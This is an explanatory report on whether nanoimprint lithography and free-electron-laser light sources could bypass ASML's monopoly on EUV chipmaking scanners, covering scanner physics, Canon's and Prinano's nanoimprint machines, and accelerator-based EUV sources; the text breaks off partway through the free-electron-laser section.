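# Whether nanoimprint and free-electron-laser lithography could bypass ASML's monopoly on EUV chipmaking tools

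## How chips are patterned and what ASML's monopoly covers

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that puts a circuit pattern onto a wafer, the silicon disc that a factory later cuts into chips. The factory repeats this step for every layer of a chip. For the densest layers of the most advanced chips, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). ASML of the Netherlands makes all the machines that print with this light. Its *Strategic report* for 2025 lists 48 of them in that year's sales. The machines cost more than $200 million each, and the newest type costs about twice as much, according to *FELs and the Future of Lithography* by Black, Nguyen and colleagues.

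ASML needs an export licence for its EUV machines, and Chinese chipmakers cannot buy them. EUV lithography is therefore a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the later stages. Two technologies are often proposed as ways around it. Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned quartz stamp into a liquid film, which is then hardened. A free-electron laser makes EUV light with a particle accelerator. Either would have to fit into a production process that chipmakers have built around projected light.

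### The lithography cycle

A chip factory builds chips one layer at a time. It first deposits a film of material, such as an insulator, on the wafer and spins a thin coat of light-sensitive resist over it. A machine called a scanner then projects the image of a mask, the master copy of the layer's pattern, onto the resist. The light changes the resist chemically, so that a developer liquid dissolves the exposed parts (in some resists, the unexposed parts) and leaves a stencil. Reactive gases etch the film through the stencil's openings. The factory strips off the remaining resist, fills the etched trenches with metal or implants ions where the design calls for it, and starts on the next layer. This cycle repeats several tens of times for each chip, according to Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light*, and ASML says the whole process, from bare wafer to finished chips, can take up to six months.

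The scanner's optics shrink the pattern on the mask, a plate about 152 mm square, to a quarter of its width and height and project it onto a field of at most 26 by 33 mm on the wafer. The wafer then moves so that the scanner can print the next field. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 90 fields. The field size limits the area of a single chip, and the largest AI processors come close to that limit. Shrinking the pattern also helps by shrinking any flaws on the mask by the same factor.

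Nanoimprint would replace the exposure and development steps in this loop but leave deposition and etching unchanged. A free-electron laser would replace only the light source.

### How fine a scanner can print

The smallest pattern that a scanner can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is the half-pitch, which is half the center-to-center distance between neighboring lines in a dense row, or the width of one line if lines and gaps are equal. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. It equals n × sin θ, where θ is the half-angle of the cone and n is the refractive index of the material between the last lens and the wafer. In air, the practical limit for NA is about 0.93. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which use 193 nm light, reach 1.35 through immersion,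 which means keeping a film of water under the lens.

The remaining term, k₁, covers all other factors, such as the angle at which light strikes the mask, corrections to the mask's pattern and the behaviour of the resist. Engineers have reduced it for decades, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. The limit arises because a row of lines with pitch p splits light into separate beams, and the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/p. The optics must collect at least two neighbouring beams to image the lines, since one beam alone produces uniform light. The sines can differ by at most 2 × NA, when the two beams pass through opposite edges of the aperture. Setting λ/p equal to 2 × NA gives a half-pitch of λ/(4 × NA), which corresponds to k₁ = 0.25.

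| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.3 | Half-pitch at the limit, k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV, but it prints lines only about three and a half times finer because EUV optics gather a much narrower cone of light. The resolutions of real tools vary around the table's middle figures. Silicon Almanac lists 38 nm for the best immersion scanners from both ASML and its Japanese competitor Nikon, and 8 nm for High-NA EUV. By 2024, the Belgian research centre imec had used High-NA EUV to print 9.5 nm lines in a single exposure. The "5 nm" or "3 nm" in the name of a chip process, or node, is a label for a generation and doesn't match any of these numbers.

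The formula also gives a limit on feature size that a tool may not reach in production. *Optical Lithography*, a field guide, defines resolution as the smallest feature that a tool can print with a specified depth of focus, since focus and exposure drift in any factory and small features tolerate less drift. The formula does not apply to nanoimprint, which forms no image with light and can copy whatever pattern is on its stamp. A free-electron laser at 13.5 nm does not change the formula's result.

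### Inside an EUV scanner

Nearly every material, including air, absorbs EUV light. The whole optical path is therefore in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of the lenses used in older scanners.

Today's scanners make their light from tin, in a laser-produced plasma (LPP) source. A generator fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, then a far stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser turns the disc into plasma at more than 200,000°C, which radiates at 13.5 nm. Black and colleagues estimate that the source uses about 1 MW of electricity to produce 500 W of usable light. Most of the remaining energy goes into heat and tin debris, and the source needs 600 litres of hydrogen a minute to protect its optics. All four authors work for xLight, an American company developing free-electron lasers to replace this source,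 so the emphasis on its faults comes from a competitor. ASML keeps raising the source's power and demonstrated a 1,000 W version in 2025. It has owned the source's developer, the American firm Cymer, since 2013, and the German company TRUMPF makes the drive laser.

A curved mirror called the collector surrounds the plasma and focuses its light at the intermediate focus, the point where the source ends and the rest of the scanner begins. Source makers normally quote their power at this point. Power at the plasma is higher, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* says the 15 W that the Chinese firm Langdao Silex announced in October 2026 is probably the power at the plasma.

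Beyond the intermediate focus, the illuminator shapes the beam and sets the angles at which it strikes the mask, which is one of the main ways to lower k₁. The mask is also a mirror, made of alternating molybdenum and silicon films under a thin ruthenium cap, with the circuit pattern in an absorbing layer on top. Masks are supplied separately from the scanner, and chipmakers and specialist mask shops write them, mostly on blanks from the Japanese firms Hoya and AGC. The projection mirrors then shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. Each mirror absorbs roughly 30% of the light, so only a small share of the source's output reaches the resist. Each must also be smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of collectors, illuminators and projection mirrors. ASML reports that Zeiss's capacity limits how many scanners ASML can build,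 and that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

One stage carries the mask and another carries the wafer, and they move in step while a slit of light sweeps across the field. ASML designs the stages and uses sensors and control software to coordinate the whole machine. This integration is much of what it sells, since outside suppliers provide about 80% of its materials by cost.

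ASML has a monopoly only on complete EUV scanners. In DUV it competes with Canon and Nikon, and a Chinese group has begun producing immersion scanners, according to a source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Several other firms hold near-monopolies on components of EUV scanners.

### Which layers need EUV, and the substitute

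DUV scanners still print most of the layers in any chip. EUV scanners print the dense ones, which in a processor are the contacts to the transistors, the lowest levels of wiring, and the cuts that divide long lines into separate pieces. The N5 process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose variants produce Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell AI processors, has up to 14 EUV layers, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* cites a figure from analysts of up to 25 for the next generation, N3.

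AI processors also depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips, the standard working memory of computers. DRAM makers use EUV more sparingly. According to TrendForce (2026), the Korean company SK hynix introduced it in 2021 in a DRAM generation called 1a. *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives four EUV layers for the later 1b generation, which SK hynix designed for the HBM4 standard, and five for its successor, 1c. Samsung went straight to its own 1c process for HBM4. ASML expects the number of EUV exposures in DRAM to rise from five in 2025 to between seven and ten in 2030, according to *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024).

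Chen counts only about ten DRAM layers that a single DUV exposure cannot print. If that is right, SK hynix now prints about half of its difficult layers without EUV, and a memory maker without EUV would have far fewer layers to convert than a processor maker.

The substitute for EUV is multiple patterning, which splits a layer too dense to print at once into several exposures or process steps. In the simplest version, the factory prints every second line, etches, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another, it prints a row of lines, deposits a thin film on their side walls and then removes the lines, leaving two walls of film in place of each one. Each round doubles the density, so two rounds take an immersion scanner from a half-pitch of about 40 nm to about 10 nm, which is in theory as fine as EUV.

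Additional exposures need their own masks, coating, development and etching, so the wafer spends longer in the factory. They also make alignment harder. When neighbouring lines come from different exposures, any misalignment changes the gap between lines in the same layer, not just the position of one layer relative to another. The side-wall method avoids much of this, but it produces only regular rows, which the factory must then cut to shape with further exposures.

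TSMC's history shows that multiple patterning with DUV can replace EUV, and why chipmakers avoid it when they can. The company made its first 7 nm chips in volume without EUV. It then introduced EUV in a version called N7+, which it describes as simpler because it needs fewer masking layers. The same trade-off returned at N3, where some layers were too fine for a single EUV exposure. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, attributes the node's higher manufacturing cost to multiple patterning with EUV. TSMC returned some layers to single exposures in a cheaper variant, N3E, at some loss of density. High-NA EUV can print such layers in one exposure, and Storms (2025) puts the saving on critical layers at 20 to 35% compared with ordinary EUV. A premium of that size decides purchases in a competitive market, but it would be unlikely to stop a government that wanted the chips anyway. The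 premium for replacing EUV with DUV should be larger, because that takes more steps than replacing High-NA with EUV.

### What a rival has to match

Fine lines alone do not make a production tool. Chipmakers judge a lithography machine on six measures, and resolution is only the most quoted.

Overlay is the distance, in nanometres, by which one layer is misaligned with the layer below. Smaller patterns tolerate less of it. If a contact has to meet a wire 12 nm wide, a misalignment of 4 nm is already a third of the wire's width. ASML combines overlay and errors in feature width into a single quantity, edge placement error, because either can make a chip fail.

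Defect density is the number of fatal flaws per square centimetre, and it largely determines yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model, with flaws scattered at random, yield equals e^(−A×D) for a chip of area A and a defect density D. At D = 0.1, a phone-sized chip of 1 cm² yields about 90%, and a chip that fills the whole 26 by 33 mm field yields about 42%. If a new patterning tool adds another 0.1, the small chip's yield falls to 82%, which a manufacturer might accept, and the large chip's falls to 18%. Designers reduce the loss by building in spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, as they do in AI processors and especially in memory. Even so, the same tool can be good enough for one product and useless for another, and large AI processors are the hardest case.

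Throughput is the number of wafers a tool patterns per hour, and availability is the share of time it is ready to work. ASML rates its main EUV model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour and its current High-NA model at 175. At 220 wafers an hour and 80% availability, one scanner makes about 4,200 passes a day. If a chip has 25 EUV layers, each wafer needs 25 passes, so the scanner can support about 170 finished wafers a day.

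In practice, scanners may process far fewer wafers than their rating. Chen estimates the actual rate from an SK hynix order worth nearly 12 trillion won, or roughly 40 scanners. If half of them serve a planned 100,000 wafers a month with five EUV layers each, each scanner handles only about 830 wafers a day, or 43 an hour at 80% availability. The estimate is fragile because SK hynix may be buying ahead for later memory generations. Chen attributes the low rate mainly to the high dose of light that production layers need. A higher dose does lengthen each exposure, which is why source power matters so much to both ASML and those trying to replace its source.

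The last measure, cost per good wafer, incorporates the others. It is the total cost of the tool, masks or stamps, resist, electricity, maintenance and every additional process step, divided by the working output. A cheap tool can easily do worse on this measure. If a new machine cuts the cost of a finished wafer by 5% but lowers yield from 80% to 75%, each working chip becomes more than 1% more expensive.

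### Three meanings of "bypass"

People who speak of bypassing ASML tend to mean one of three things, and the evidence for one often says little about the others.

One is a rival tool, a complete patterning machine from another vendor that chipmakers buy in place of an EUV scanner. Canon's nanoimprint machines are the leading candidate. A rival tool has to compete on all six measures at once, at least for some layers of some chips, because its customers can buy from ASML instead. If it succeeds, ASML's monopoly ends for those layers.

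Another kind of rival technology would replace only one part of ASML's tool. Black and colleagues propose using a single free-electron laser to supply light to eight High-NA scanners, which ASML makes. The laser would replace the tin-plasma source, but the current suppliers would still provide the optics and stages, and ASML would still sell the complete machine. Chipmakers might get more light for less electricity, but they would depend on ASML as much as before, and a factory that cannot buy the scanner could not use the laser.

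The third is a way for a country denied EUV, in practice China, to make advanced chips anyway. The alternative is having no such chips, so low throughput and high cost matter less if the state is willing to pay. Multiple patterning with DUV already partly serves this purpose. A domestic EUV scanner would serve it better, and it could use a plasma source, an accelerator or any other bright enough source. But the country would have to build every part of the machine, including the mirrors and stages. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, drawing on reports by Reuters and the Korea Herald, describes a prototype in Shenzhen that generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by October 2026. Beijing's target for chips is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

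## The case that nanoimprint can replace EUV

Nanoimprint lithography (NIL) patterns a chip with a quartz stamp, called the template, instead of a projected image. Its proponents argue that it can do an EUV scanner's work without the light source and projection mirrors, the hardest parts of a scanner to build. Lin and Guo (2025), in *30 years of nanoimprint*, call it the primary alternative to EUV for the finest silicon circuits. The Japanese company Canon sells the most advanced nanoimprint machine. In *Nanoimprint lithography semiconductor manufacturing system that covers diverse applications with simple patterning* (2023), Canon claims the machine can print lines 14 nm wide and expects it to reach 10 nm with better templates.

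Koch and Patel (2025) argue in *Nanoimprint Lithography* that nanoimprint will not replace EUV. But they agree that it can in theory match or exceed EUV's resolution, and that a factory could adopt it without changing the later manufacturing steps.

The companies behind nanoimprint often claim less for it than its admirers do. Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), which makes the templates for Canon's machine, says its newest template can replace "a portion" of the EUV process. Takeishi, a Canon executive, said Canon was not trying to compete directly with ASML's EUV and that the two technologies could coexist, according to Ferra.ru's *Canon начнет выпуск установок для нанопечатной литографии уже в этом году*.

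### How Canon's machine prints a field

Canon's FPA-1200NZ2C patterns one field at a time. The field is the same size as a scanner's, so a factory can print a few layers with nanoimprint and the rest with the scanners it already has. *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits* (Sreenivasan, 2017) gives the fullest account of the process. Sreenivasan worked on the process at both the University of Texas at Austin and Canon's American subsidiary, Canon Nanotechnologies.

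The factory first coats the wafer with an adhesion layer less than 5 nm thick. Inkjet nozzles inside the machine then place 10,000 to 100,000 drops of resist, each around a trillionth of a litre, on the field. Areas of the template with many recesses take up more liquid than flat areas, so the even film used with a scanner would not work. Software works out beforehand where each drop should go. The machine prints the drops for only one field at a time because uncovered drops evaporate unevenly.

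The template is a standard quartz mask plate with a hollow cut into its back, which leaves the patterned area about 1 mm thick. Gas pressure bends this thin part outwards by 10 to 15 micrometres, so its centre touches the drops first. As the machine lets the template flatten, contact spreads towards the edges and drives out the air. The drops merge, and capillary action, the effect that draws water up a narrow tube, pulls resist into the recesses. Resnick (2026), in *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography*, a presentation from Canon Nanotechnologies, reports that this takes less than a twentieth of an atmosphere of pressure, at room temperature.

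The machine makes its final alignment while the resist is still liquid. Gratings on the template and the wafer overlap to form a moiré pattern, in which a small shift between the gratings moves the fringes much further. Microscopes read these patterns at the corners of the field and detect misalignments of less than 1 nm. The wafer stage corrects position and rotation errors, and sixteen actuators squeeze the template's sides to correct its size and shape. Newer machines also use a laser to heat selected parts of the field, which corrects finer distortions. Filling and alignment together take about 1.1 seconds, which is most of the time spent on each field.

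Ultraviolet light shining through the template then hardens the resist, and the machine pulls the template away in about a tenth of a second. A release coating makes the resist stick about 25 times more strongly to the wafer than to the template, so the pattern stays on the wafer.

A thin film of resist also remains under the pattern, because the template never quite reaches the wafer. The factory must etch away this residual layer before it can etch the material below. That etch also eats into the raised lines, so the residual layer must be nearly uniform and thin compared with their height. For lines 20 nm wide and 50 nm tall, Sreenivasan gives a mean thickness of 13 to 25 nm and a variation of about 3 nm.

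### Why resolution depends on the template

Nanoimprint does not project an image, so the Rayleigh criterion does not limit it. In Canon's machine, a quartz template shapes the resist and ultraviolet light only has to harden it, so the machine can print features many times smaller than the light's wavelength. Sreenivasan cites laboratory experiments that copied details smaller than 3 nm, and dense lines with a half-pitch below 7 nm, about as fine as a High-NA EUV scanner can print.

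Proponents also point to the randomness of EUV exposure. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a photon from a DUV scanner, so the same dose of light contains far fewer photons. By chance, a very small feature may receive too few of them and print badly. A chipmaker can raise the dose, but then every wafer takes longer. A nanoimprint template maker writes the pattern only once, and so can use a slow resist that needs a high dose. Resnick says such resists give smoother lines. Koch and Patel agree that this is an advantage and expect it to grow as features shrink.

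Imprinting can also save process steps. Kioxia, the Japanese memory maker that has worked longest with Canon's machine, says in *Design process integration enabling the productivity enhancement for nanoimprint lithography* (2022) that a single imprint gives fine lines in fewer steps than self-aligned quadruple patterning, which is two rounds of the side-wall method.

A template can also have recesses of several depths, so one imprint can form a three-dimensional shape. This is mainly useful for dual damascene, a way of making wiring in which the factory fills the trenches for the wires and the holes for the vertical connections with metal together. Optical lithography normally prints the trenches and holes separately. Kioxia imprinted both at once and transferred the structure over an entire wafer, with lines and spaces of 40-odd nanometres. DUV can comfortably print features of that size,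 so the experiment supports the claim that nanoimprint saves steps but provides little evidence about whether it can replace EUV.

One drawback of faithful copying is that the template largely fixes the width of an imprinted line, whereas a scanner operator can correct a line that prints too wide by adjusting dose and focus. Kioxia acknowledges that nanoimprint offers fewer such adjustments and says chip designers would have to follow rules specific to the method.

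Nanoimprint also has mechanical limits. Tall, narrow features tend to break or collapse when the template pulls away, so Sreenivasan keeps their height to about two and a half times their width. By the same ratios, lines 10 nm wide could be only about 25 nm tall and would need a residual layer of roughly 6 to 12 nm. Any hard particle thicker than that layer can damage the template. Finer patterns therefore require a cleaner machine, even though optics does not limit how fine they can be.

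### Making the templates

Resolution depends on the template, so much of the difficulty of printing fine lines moves from the chip factory to the template maker. The template has to carry the pattern at its final size because nanoimprint lacks a scanner's fourfold reduction. An electron-beam writer draws the pattern in resist on a quartz plate, and the maker then etches it into the quartz. Canon calls the finished plate a mask.

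Even without fourfold reduction, a template may take no longer to write than a photomask, according to both Sreenivasan and Koch and Patel. Modern photomasks carry many tiny extra shapes that correct for distortions in the optics. Sreenivasan says these have brought the smallest features on a photomask down to less than 1.3 times the size of those on the wafer, across an area 16 times that of a template. Koch and Patel put the smallest features at about 40 nm on an advanced photomask and 20 nm on a comparable template, and add that only the best mask writers could write the template that quickly.

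Inspecting the templates is harder. Resnick reports that electron-beam inspection has fine enough resolution but is too slow, while optical inspection is fast enough but too coarse. Template makers can repair flaws with an electron beam, but repairs to the finest patterns remain largely untested.

Templates wear out, and writing each one with an electron beam would take at least eight hours. The maker therefore writes one master and copies it by nanoimprint, pressing it into resist on a blank quartz plate and etching the pattern into the quartz. Koch and Patel describe two rounds of copying, from master to submaster and from submaster to the working templates that print wafers. Canon builds a separate machine for this, with a target of four copies an hour, and DNP has one at its factory. In a test that Resnick reports, the position errors of three copies from one master differed by less than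 half a nanometre.

Sreenivasan's economic case depends on this copying. If one master yields 100 replicas and each replica prints 1,000 wafers, the master is enough for 100,000 wafers. Koch and Patel say customers get far fewer wafers from each template, which would reduce the total proportionally.

In December 2025, DNP (2025) announced a template with lines 10 nm wide. The company drew lines with an electron-beam writer, then applied one round of the side-wall method, self-aligned double patterning. A chip factory that uses this method repeats it on every wafer, whereas DNP needs it only for the template, which is a real saving if the template lasts long enough.

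However, the announcement covers only rows of parallel lines. For processor layers, DNP would have to add gaps and line ends to the template, or the chipmaker would have to cut the lines in a separate step.

DNP links its 10 nm lines to the "1.4 nm generation" of processors, while Canon links the same width to the 2 nm node. Lines and spaces of 10 nm would match the theoretical limit of an ordinary EUV scanner. AnandTech's *Canon Prepares Nanoimprint Lithography Tool To Challenge EUV Scanners* says the 14 nm that Canon currently claims is also on a par with such scanners.

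The measurements Resnick published in March 2026 are for coarser patterns, with lines of 19 nm and up on masters, and 26 nm lines and 17 to 20 nm holes on replicas. In February 2026, one of the three nanoimprint papers in SPIE's *Novel Patterning Technologies 2026* was about integration "toward" half-pitches between 10 and 19 nm, so nanoimprint at these dimensions is still under development.

DNP has begun evaluating its templates and aims to start mass production in 2027. It is targeting nanoimprint sales of 4 billion yen (roughly $25 million) in fiscal 2030, about an eighth of the price of one EUV scanner. This suggests that DNP itself expects nanoimprint to be a niche product then.

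### From laboratory method to Canon product

The basic idea of nanoimprint is older than EUV scanners. Susumu Fujimori, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, patented a form of ultraviolet nanoimprint in 1979, according to Asia Times' *Canon on cusp of nanoimprint chip-making revolution* (2022). But most histories start with Stephen Chou of the University of Minnesota. The encyclopedia article *Nanoimprint lithography* credits Chou with the invention and traces it to a 1995 paper in *Applied Physics Letters* and a patent application that year.

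Chou's early method pressed a mould into heated plastic. Heat and high pressure make nanometre alignment very difficult, so chipmaking needed a version that used less of both. Grant Willson introduced the forerunner of Canon's process in 1999, and researchers from the University of Texas at Austin founded Molecular Imprints in 2001 to develop it. DNP started work on templates in 2003 and Canon on machines in 2004. Canon bought Molecular Imprints' semiconductor business in 2014 and renamed it Canon Nanotechnologies.

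In July 2017, Canon announced that it had delivered an FPA-1200NZ2C nanoimprint machine to the Yokkaichi plant of Toshiba Memory, which was renamed Kioxia in 2019 (Canon, 2017). Canon hoped for mass production by 2019, but it had not begun by the end of that year. In October 2023, Canon launched the FPA-1200NZ2C commercially, opening sales to other customers six years after it delivered a machine with the same model name to Yokkaichi.

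A year later, Canon shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a consortium backed by the University of Texas at Austin (Canon, 2024). The institute planned to use it for research and prototypes.

### Trials at the memory makers

Canon's partners chose memory as the first market because memory chips have spare cells and so tolerate more defects than processors. Sreenivasan puts the acceptable defect density for memory at one to ten per square centimetre, 100 to 1,000 times the level for processors. Memory makers also compete hard on price, so a cheaper patterning step attracts them. The partners started with flash, which keeps data when the power is off, because its layers need less exact alignment than those of DRAM.

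Kioxia is the furthest along. Asia Times reported in 2022 that the company planned to mass-produce flash memory with nanoimprint in 2025, but in October 2025 Koch and Patel still described it as trying out the tool. The delay may be partly because flash makers have, since the 2010s, increased capacity mainly by stacking cells vertically, which reduces the need for finer lines.

In March 2026, Resnick told a technical audience that defect levels were stable enough for mass production of flash, but also that defects would decide how chipmakers use nanoimprint in production. Two Canon engineers go a little further in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, an interview on the company's website, saying that customers are making "final adjustments" to their production lines and that full-scale adoption is the last remaining stage. Canon sells the equipment, and Kioxia has not announced that it has reached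 that stage.

SK hynix joined Toshiba in developing nanoimprint before 2017 and has since tested Canon's machines. When Korean media reported that it was aiming to use nanoimprint for commercial flash production, the company denied that it would do so in 2025 (Fan, *SK Hynix denies using NIL equipment for 3D NAND production in 2025*). For DRAM, it has chosen ASML's newest machines, and in September 2026 it said it aimed to use High-NA EUV in mass production by 2028 (Choi, 2026, *SK hynix*).

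The American company Micron has tested nanoimprint for DRAM. SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own* describes a 2024 conference talk on the work by Tomohiro Iwaki, a lithography engineer at Micron's Japanese subsidiary. Iwaki said that nanoimprint could print a pitch of 40 nm (a half-pitch of 20 nm). This is too fine for a single DUV exposure but easy for EUV. He proposed nanoimprint for the less demanding layers, as a complement to EUV. Defect levels still needed checking, and template cost was a concern. Micron introduced its first EUV-based DRAM in 2025 and plans to use more EUV in its 1-delta generation, according to TrendForce.

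Iwaki's proposal is easier to defend than full replacement. If nanoimprint took over the difficult DRAM layers that Chen estimates SK hynix still prints without EUV, it would mostly replace DUV exposures and the extra etching and deposition they require. ASML would lose some DUV sales and perhaps some future EUV sales, but the layers now printed with EUV would still be printed that way.

Canon has also found a way to use the same technique to level an uneven wafer, by pressing a blank glass plate into drops of liquid before the next lithography step, whichever tool performs it. According to Head Topics' *キヤノン、ウエハー平坦化技術やArFドライ露光装置を紹介へ…SEMICON Japan 2026*, Canon plans to present this at the SEMICON Japan trade fair in December 2026, along with a 193 nm dry scanner, its first new one in about 24 years. The new scanner suggests that Canon is not relying on nanoimprint alone.

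### Prinano's two machines

Prinano, a company in Hangzhou, China, is developing its own nanoimprint machines. It says it has delivered one to a Chinese customer and has used another to make photonic chips, which handle light instead of electrical signals. The two machines work differently, so success with one is weak evidence that the other works.

Like Canon's machine, the PL-SR that Prinano delivered places drops of resist with inkjets and prints one field after another. Prinano shipped it on 1 August 2025, according to Li's *China ships first NIL lithography tool as 300-plus firms mobilize to rival*. *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool that stamps nanoscale processor designs*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the customer makes specialty chips and had to test the machine before using it in production.

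eefocus gives a residual layer of less than 10 nm with a variation of less than 2 nm, both tighter than Sreenivasan's figures for Canon's process. These numbers describe the quality of the resist film, though, and good film is only one condition for a working chip. The same account says the machine has initially completed "R&D verification" for memory, small displays, photonic chips and packaging, which is a stage before production. A report that TrendForce summarises considers the PL-SR a good fit for flash memory but says its delivery does not mean it can make processors at the 5 nm node.

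Prinano used the other machine, the PL-AS, for the photonic chips. In June 2026 it said it had "validated mass production" of them on 8-inch (200 mm) wafers with Shenzhen Litra Technology, without any DUV lithography, according to Liu's *Chinese start-up claims nanoimprint tech can mass-produce optical chips without ASML gear*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* notes that the company gave no production volumes, yields, defect densities or customer shipments. Prinano has therefore announced a successful manufacturing trial, but volume production is unconfirmed.

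The PL-AS is an "air-cushion" press. It appears to work like an older machine from Nanonex, a company founded by the inventors of nanoimprint. This kind of press patterns the whole wafer in a single pressing, using gas to push the template and wafer together with equal pressure everywhere, even where their surfaces are slightly uneven. Gaia Science's *Full-Wafer Imprintor with Alignment and Photolithography* describes the Nanonex version as handling wafers up to 8 inches across.

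Printing a whole wafer at once is fast and limits the harm from a damaged template. In Canon's process, a flaw on the template appears in every field the template prints, while a flaw on a whole-wafer template appears once per wafer.

A single large template is harder to align accurately. Canon's machine can shift and reshape its template for each field, but a single large one cannot correct for small errors that differ across the wafer, especially if a scanner has printed the layer below field by field. Nanonex specifies alignment only to within a micrometre, whereas Sreenivasan says advanced memory needs better than 5 nm.

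This limitation matters less for photonic chips. Many have few layers to align, and their waveguides, the channels that carry light, are typically hundreds of nanometres wide. They also contain many repeating structures, such as gratings and rings, which a template copies well. Liu, Lin and colleagues at the University of Michigan have also used nanoimprint instead of electron beams or DUV to make silicon nitride photonic chips. None of these chips needs EUV, so Prinano's result is relevant to China's need for DUV scanners but not to its need for EUV.

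Photonics also has fewer established production lines to displace. Thomas Uhrmann of EV Group, an Austrian maker of nanoimprint equipment, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Nanoimprint Finally Finds Its Footing* that the technology will spread through new applications that lack an established manufacturing process. Processors and DRAM already have one, and their factories have paid for their scanners.

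## The case for free-electron lasers as a shared light source

Proponents of free-electron lasers (FELs) argue that finer features will need more EUV light than tin plasma can supply, and that one accelerator could supply many scanners at once. KEK, Japan's High Energy Accelerator Research Organization, has worked on a design since 2015. The American company xLight is building a prototype.

### Why chipmakers want more light

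An EUV photon carries about 92 electronvolts (eV), according to *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026). Engineers measure exposure as a dose, the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of resist. At that photon energy, a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) delivers only about 20 photons per square nanometre. The same dose of 193 nm DUV light would deliver nearly 300.

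Photons land at random, so neighbouring spots receive different numbers even under uniform light. If a spot absorbs N photons on average, the actual number typically differs by about √N, which is a larger share when N is small. SemiWiki's *How secondary electrons worsen EUV stochastics* gives an average of 54 photons for a spot 2 nm square at an absorbed dose of 20 mJ/cm². The typical deviation is 14% for that spot and 27% for one 1 nm square. A chip has billions of features, so a few will absorb far more or fewer photons than average and print as broken lines, bridges between lines or missing contacts. Increasingly, this randomness limits manufacturing more than resolution does, as IBM's chief patterning engineer Gabor argues in *Beyond High-NA EUV*.

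The direct remedy is a higher dose. A contact half as wide has a quarter of the area, so it needs four times the dose to receive as many photons. Black and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that blur³ × roughness² × dose stays roughly constant for resists. By that rule, halving the roughness of a line's edge also takes four times the dose, unless the resist improves. In *Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography*, Levinson (2024) expects doses to approach or exceed 100 mJ/cm² soon.

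A higher dose also slows the scanner. SemiWiki estimates that with a 500 W source, doses above 100 mJ/cm² reduce throughput to below 100 wafers an hour. A more powerful source restores the speed. ASML expects an increase from 600 W to 1,000 W to raise throughput from 220 to about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026).

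More light solves only part of the problem. An absorbed EUV photon frees electrons, which scatter through the resist and cause most of the chemical change. These electrons add their own randomness. In SemiWiki's model, that randomness declines more slowly with dose than photon noise does, so extra light brings diminishing returns.

Future demand for light also depends heavily on resist chemistry. Levinson notes that the molecular clusters in one tin-based resist sit 1.8 nm apart, which is coarse for lines 8 nm wide. Finer resists need more light because each absorbed photon changes a smaller volume. Levinson estimates the effect by dividing a 20 nm film into cubes that each absorb one photon. If the film absorbs 63% of the light, cubes 1 nm wide need about 47 mJ/cm², and cubes half that width need eight times as much. The required dose would rise more slowly with resists built from tall,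 narrow units.

Past forecasts of demand for EUV source power were too high. KEK's design paper, *EUV-FEL Light Source for Future Lithography* by Nakamura, Kato and colleagues (2023), cites an estimate that fast scanners would need more than 1 kW from the 3 nm node onwards. TSMC has since made 3 nm chips in volume with weaker sources.

### How electrons produce EUV light

In KEK's design, an electron gun releases bunches of about 375 million electrons, 162.5 million times a second. A short accelerator raises each electron's energy to about 11 million electronvolts (MeV), and the main accelerator raises it to 800 MeV. Both accelerators consist of superconducting metal cavities filled with microwaves, and each bunch enters a cavity when the electric field will push it forward. A curved row of magnets then squeezes the bunch to a length of 39 femtoseconds, or about 12 micrometres.

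The bunch next enters the undulator, a long row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swing from side to side, which makes them emit light forward.

This light gradually overtakes the electrons, an effect known as slippage. The electrons travel slightly slower than light, and their wavy path is longer than the light's straight one. At one particular wavelength, the electrons fall behind by exactly one wavelength for every period of the magnets. Light of that wavelength stays in step with the electrons' swing and keeps drawing energy from them, while other wavelengths drift out of step. Black and colleagues give the favoured wavelength as:

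λ = λu / (2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

Here λu is the length of one magnet period, K is a measure of the magnets' strength, and γ is the electrons' energy divided by 0.511 MeV, the energy equivalent of an electron's mass. In the bracket, the 1 accounts for the electrons' lower speed and K²/2 for their longer path.

At 800 MeV, γ is about 1,566. With an illustrative magnet period of 28 mm and K of about 1.65, λu/(2γ²) is 5.7 nm and the bracket is 2.36, which gives 13.5 nm. The divisor 2γ² is almost five million, so a magnet period of a few centimetres can produce light with a wavelength of a few nanometres.

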